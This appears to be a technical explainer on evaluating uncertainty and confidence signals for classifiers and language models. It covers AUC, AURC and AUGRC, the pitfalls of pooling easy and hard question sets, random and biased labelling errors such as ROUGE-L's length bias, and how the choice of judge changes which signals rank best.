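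Galil and colleagues also consider the altered models in the DenseNet experiment artificial, because a real classifier that changed its prediction for an image would probably change its confidence too. They question whether a model whose errors all have the lowest confidence estimates its uncertainty no better than the original. They did not see the effect among the real classifiers they tested. Accuracy and AUC were strongly correlated within families of similar classifiers, but positively in some families and negatively in others. This is good evidence against a general bias in favour of inaccurate models, but a difference in accuracy could still explain why two particular models have different AUCs.

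The excess AURC (E-AURC) was an earlier attempt to remove the influence of accuracy. It is the signal's AURC minus the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same outputs would have. Ding and colleagues criticised it for ignoring accuracy, and Galil and colleagues for still depending on it. Both criticisms have some merit. A perfect ranking has an E-AURC of 0 at any accuracy, just as its AUC is always 1. But a useless constant signal has an E-AURC of about 0.18 when 20% of outputs are wrong and 0.32 when 80% are.

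Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, help explain why such a gap is hard to interpret. They compare a model's accuracy at each coverage with that of a perfect ranking, and the E-AURC is the area between the two curves. The signal's poor ranking is only one of five sources they identify for the gap. The others are questions with no predictable answer, a model too weak for the task, a small test set, and practical problems such as a change in the data.

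Comparisons between classifiers can also depend on temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier after training. It divides the raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. With three or more options, this can change which of two outputs has the higher confidence. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to the options for one image, and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 to those for another. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The top values become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second image now has the higher confidence. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the AUC of most classifiers and removed most of the gap between the worst classifier families and the middling ones. A comparison is therefore unfair if only one of the classifiers has been temperature-scaled.

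### How much a confident error counts

The AURC gives a very high weight to confident errors. If outputs are ordered from most to least confident, an error in position j is among the kept outputs at every coverage from j/n upwards. When the user keeps k outputs, it adds 1/k to the risk. As Lei and colleagues show, its total contribution to the AURC is therefore

(1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n).

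For large n, the sum is close to ln(n/j), the logarithmic weighting that *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) derives.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this weight excessive and propose the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. This curve plots the number of errors among the kept outputs divided by the total number of outputs, rather than by the number kept. An error's contribution then falls steadily with its position in the ranking from most to least confident.

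| Position of the error among 1,000 outputs | Added to the AURC | Added to the AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.0075 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0023 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 900 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

An error on the most confident output adds almost eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. The AURC's heavy weight on the most confident outputs suits a user who keeps only a few outputs, since one error among ten kept outputs is a risk of 10%. However, a handful of outputs can then determine the result of a comparison.

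On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one system had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, mainly because of a few confident errors. Four of the 446 errors made by the system with the worse AURC were among its most confident 27% of images and caused the first four peaks in its risk. For both systems, the most confidently misclassified images were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so the AURC may amplify the effect of mislabelled data. In a comparison of 13 signals on six datasets, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three signals on five datasets.

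The AUGRC depends only on the AUC and the error rate π:

AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + π²/2.

In the example of twelve outputs, it is 0.104, and it rises to 0.115 if the output at 0.70 is also wrong. Like the AURC, it gets worse when the model is less accurate.

The formula also settles part of the dispute, because π is the same for two signals that score the same outputs, so the signal with the higher AUC always has the lower AUGRC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes this and confirms the formula on its own data to within 0.00001. It therefore treats the AUGRC as adding no independent evidence, and reports the AUC together with results at a chosen operating point. Those results can favor a different signal than the AUC does. In one of its tests, the signal with the lower AUC did better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, although the study regards that gap as unresolved.

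When models differ in accuracy, the right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. The AUC measures how well a signal finds its model's errors, while the AUGRC measures how many errors the model makes that the signal then misses. A model with 10% errors and an AUC of 0.70 has an AUGRC of 0.032, and a model with 20% errors would need an AUC of 0.925 to match it. In the share-price example, the AUGRC is 0.025 for the 95% model and 0.18 for the 40% model. This is the same order as the AURC gives, so the objection from Galil and colleagues would apply to the AUGRC too. None of these areas accounts for some errors being more serious than others, as Lei and colleagues prove for the AURC.

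Recent studies often report several measures instead of choosing one. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports accuracy, AUC, AUGRC and the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports the AUC, the AURC and the risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Both papers average the areas over random orders of tied outputs, because the results would otherwise depend on the order of the outputs in the file.

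Even two AURC values may not be comparable, because some researchers average over only part of the curve. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a claim that checking whether entropy changes in a single direction across a model's reasoning steps gives a better signal than all simple alternatives. The original paper did not state which coverages its AURC included, so the reproduction computed the area both over the whole curve and up to a coverage of 73.7%. The claim failed under both versions, since the entropy at the final step did better in six of eight comparisons than the number of steps that broke the pattern.

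### Pooling easy and hard questions

A benchmark often combines several sets of questions. The pooled AUC then also compares errors from one set with correct outputs from another, and these pairs can dominate the result. Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions and gets 5% wrong, and 1,000 hard questions and gets 60% wrong. Within each set the signal is useless, with an AUC of 0.5, but every output in the hard set has a higher signal than every output in the easy set. The pooled AUC is then about 0.81.

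| Error from | Correct output from | Share of pairs | In the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | Easy set | 65.0% | All |
| Hard set | Hard set | 27.4% | Half |
| Easy set | Easy set | 5.4% | Half |
| Easy set | Hard set | 2.3% | None |

The pooled AUC is 0.81. A threshold between the two sets flags 600 of the 650 errors and 400 of the 1,350 correct outputs, so KS is 0.923 − 0.296 ≈ 0.63. This AUC counts as "excellent" on Hosmer and Lemeshow's scale, but the signal only tells the two sets apart. A label naming each question's set would have the same AUC and KS.

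If questions arrive unsorted and in roughly this mixture, the signal is useful, because checking the half of the outputs with the highest values catches 92% of the errors. The pooled AUC is misleading if the user asks only hard questions or can already tell which questions are hard, because the signal then adds nothing. The pooled AUC also depends on the mixture, and would be 0.76 with nine easy questions for every hard one. Researchers who combine equal numbers of questions from available benchmarks are therefore measuring a mixture that may not exist anywhere else.

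Pooling can also hide a signal that works. If the AUC were 0.75 within each set, but every hard question had a lower signal value than every easy one, the pooled AUC would be only 0.27. This can happen when the sets call for different kinds of answers, for example if the hard questions have short, fixed-format answers with little entropy.

A milder version of this occurred in a study of DiffusionGemma, an open Google model that can settle many tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured the entropy of each token when the model settled on it, using 100 answers to 20 maths problems and 100 answers to 20 factual questions.

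| Questions | Accuracy | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 76% | 0.749 | 0.602 to 0.879 |
| Factual recall | 91% | 0.471 | 0.383 to 0.544 |
| Pooled across tasks | – | 0.437 | – |

The tasks differ in both accuracy and typical entropy, so the pooled AUC partly compares maths with other tasks. It is lower than either of the separate AUCs and, read alone, would suggest that the model is slightly more confident when it is wrong, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Asaria and colleagues reject this reading and draw conclusions only from the separate results. These support the narrower conclusion that entropy separates errors from correct answers on maths problems. They show no sign that it does so on factual questions, but this evidence is weak because only nine factual answers were wrong.

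The same problem arises when researchers pool outputs from several versions of a model. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained five versions of a classifier on different parts of its data and calibrated each with its own temperature, so a confidence of 0.9 from one version may not be equivalent to 0.9 from another. According to the study, the AURC of the pooled outputs can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs. The study bases its conclusions on the separate values.

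Comparing correct and incorrect outputs only within the same test set removes the effect of differences between sets. The result is an average of the sets' separate AUCs, weighted by the number of correct-incorrect pairs in each. Reporting the separate AUCs as well shows where the signal works, though each set then needs enough errors for a reliable estimate.

### Random mistakes in the labels

The calculations so far assume that every label of correct or incorrect is right, but human and automatic judges both make mistakes. Let a be the share of the outputs labelled incorrect that are really correct, and b the share of those labelled correct that are really incorrect. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the signal, both groups become mixtures. With C and W as the cumulative distributions for truly correct and truly incorrect outputs, the gap between the labelled groups at any value of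 the signal is

[(1 − b)C + bW] − [(1 − a)W + aC] = (1 − a − b)(C − W).

The measured KS is therefore the true KS multiplied by 1 − a − b.

The same factor applies to the AUC. A pair of outputs, one labelled incorrect and one labelled correct, has two right labels with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and its chance of being in the right order is then the true AUC. With probability ab both labels are wrong, and the chance is 1 − AUC. In the remaining cases the two outputs are really of the same kind, so the chance is one half. Adding these up gives

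measured AUC − ½ = (1 − a − b)(true AUC − ½).

This result is well known in machine learning. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent formula. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with showing in 2015 that optimising the AUC on corrupted labels gives the same best classifier as optimising it on clean labels.

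A low rate of labeling mistakes can have a large effect when true errors are rare. Suppose a judge mislabels 3% of correct outputs and 3% of incorrect ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are really wrong, the judge labels about 48 of them incorrect, along with about 28 correct outputs. So a is 0.37, while b is only 0.002. The table shows how mislabeling affects a signal with a true AUC of 0.85 and a true KS of 0.54, the value implied by that AUC in the equal-variance normal model.

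| True error rate | Labelled incorrect but really correct (a) | 1 − a − b | Measured AUC | Measured KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 37% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Random labeling errors don't change the order of two signals tested on the same labels, because they shrink each AUC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. They can distort comparisons between models, though. If the old model is wrong on 50% of outputs and the new one on 5%, the AUC can fall from 0.83 to 0.72 even though the new model's signal is just as good.

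*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula: measured AUC = AUC × (1 − 2p) + p, where p is the share of outputs the judge mislabels. This is correct only if a and b both equal p, as they do when half of the outputs are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, it gives 0.83 instead of 0.72.

Checking some of the labels by hand gives estimates of a and b. Dividing the measured KS statistic, or the measured AUC minus 0.5, by 1 − a − b then recovers its true value. In the example with 5% model errors, (0.72 − 0.5)/0.63 = 0.35, which gives the true AUC of 0.85. When model errors are rare, it is most efficient to check the outputs labelled incorrect, because there are few of them and they contain most of the labelling mistakes. The correction works only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the signal.

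### Labels that share a bias with the signal

Labelling mistakes can also inflate an AUC if they occur mostly on outputs with a high signal. Suppose half of a model's 1,000 answers are long, and 20% of both the long and the short answers are wrong, so length does not predict errors. If an automatic rule wrongly marks 30% of the correct long answers as incorrect, it labels 220 long and 100 short answers incorrect in total. Flagging the long answers now seems to catch 69% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 41%, which gives an apparent AUC of 0.64 and an apparent KS of 0.28.

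Common labelling rules have such a bias. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both an answer and a reference answer. It then calculates an F1 score from the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or about 0.29, because five of its six words are not in the reference. Many studies count an answer as correct only if it reaches 0.3 or 0.5, so they would mark this correct answer as wrong.

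Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested how much the rule for labelling answers as correct or incorrect matters. They combined seven labelling rules with four question sets, four small open models and eight kinds of uncertainty signal, and tried some rules with several thresholds. The models had to answer in one short, complete sentence. Four people each assessed 450 of the answers.

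The most common version of the rule, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, gave nearly every answer the same label and had a kappa of 0 with the human assessments, which is no better than chance. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1, kappa rose to about 0.2 and 0.46. A large language model acting as judge reached 0.80 to 0.85, almost as high as the agreement between the human assessors. However, the word-overlap rule that Li and colleagues used on TriviaQA agreed well with human judgement.

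Answer length correlated with both the labels and some of the signals. Under eight of the eleven versions of the rules, longer answers were less likely to count as correct, with correlations of −0.4 to −0.7. The probability of the whole answer had an absolute correlation of 0.9 with length. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with length, but one trained on the language model's judgements had none. The first probe had apparently learned to detect long answers because they were more often labelled incorrect in its training data.

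These shared biases changed the ranking of the signals. Length alone was competitive under the word-overlap rules but came last when a language model judged the answers. The ranking was more stable across the three rules that agreed best with people. Santilli and colleagues also prove that any property that affects both the labels and the signal can change the ranking. They suggest writing style as one less obvious possibility when a model states its confidence and another model judges the answer.

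### How far results fall with better labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how the performance of published uncertainty signals changes when a language model replaces ROUGE-L as the judge of answers. It tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Performance changed most for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

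| Signal | AUC with ROUGE-L labels | AUC with a language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. The AUC of perplexity, a measure based on the average log probability per token, falls by 0.268. The study reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure is a share of the lower AUC. As a share of the ROUGE-L result, the drop is 31%. Perplexity loses about three quarters of its apparent advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

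Judging correctness with ROUGE-L rather than a language model sometimes lowers a signal's AUC. For Llama, the average AUC over the three sets was slightly lower with ROUGE-L for perplexity (0.715 compared with 0.725) and semantic entropy (0.751 compared with 0.760), and clearly lower for length-normalised entropy (0.547 compared with 0.617).

Answer length explains some of the changes in AUC better than others. For Mistral, Eigenscore and eRank, which measure variation in the model's internal activations, had correlations of 0.89 and 0.80 with answer length, and the AUC of both fell a lot. Perplexity's AUC fell even more, although its correlation with length was −0.42. A bias against long answers should have lowered perplexity's AUC under ROUGE-L, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

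The evidence that the language model is the better judge comes from 200 of Mistral's answers, each assessed by three people. The language model's agreement with these people was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures do not represent agreement on ordinary answers. They still show that people usually sided with the language model when the two methods conflicted.

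In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding or changing any information. On NQ-Open, the AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

The study also used plain answer length as a signal, this time with the language model's labels and with five example answers in the prompt. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions.

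| Signal | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer did as well as Eigenscore and better than perplexity. Semantic entropy did better than length on average for both models, so the study's claim that length can rival or exceed it is too strong for these averages. But for Mistral, the average length of ten samples came close to semantic entropy and did slightly better on one of the three sets (0.705 compared with 0.698).

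Length therefore carried information about errors here, but it came last in Santilli and colleagues' tests under the same kind of judge. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues always asked for a full sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for concise answers and counted a refusal as a hallucination, and a refusal is probably longer than an answer of one or two words. Because length is easy to measure, it is a useful baseline in any comparison, and a complicated signal that cannot beat it adds little.

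### Choosing the judge that suits the signal

Researchers can also make a favoured signal look better by choosing a labelling rule that suits it. To test this, Ielanskyi and colleagues chose, for each of 14 signals, the rule and settings that ranked it highest. They then compared how often each signal finished in the top three with how often it did so when they averaged over several language-model judges.

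| Signal | Top three with averaged judges | Top three with the most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

A signal that is usually mediocre can therefore look like one of the best in a paper that uses a single rule for judging correctness, if that rule favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. The standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04 with one judge, and using four judges roughly halved it. Where possible, they prefer tasks whose answers a program can check exactly, such as maths or programming.

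Averaging across judges does not help if they all share a bias with the signal. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model to judge the answers and to compute the signal, because its mistakes could affect both and make the signal look better than it is. They recommend comparing any judge with human assessments before using it on a new task.
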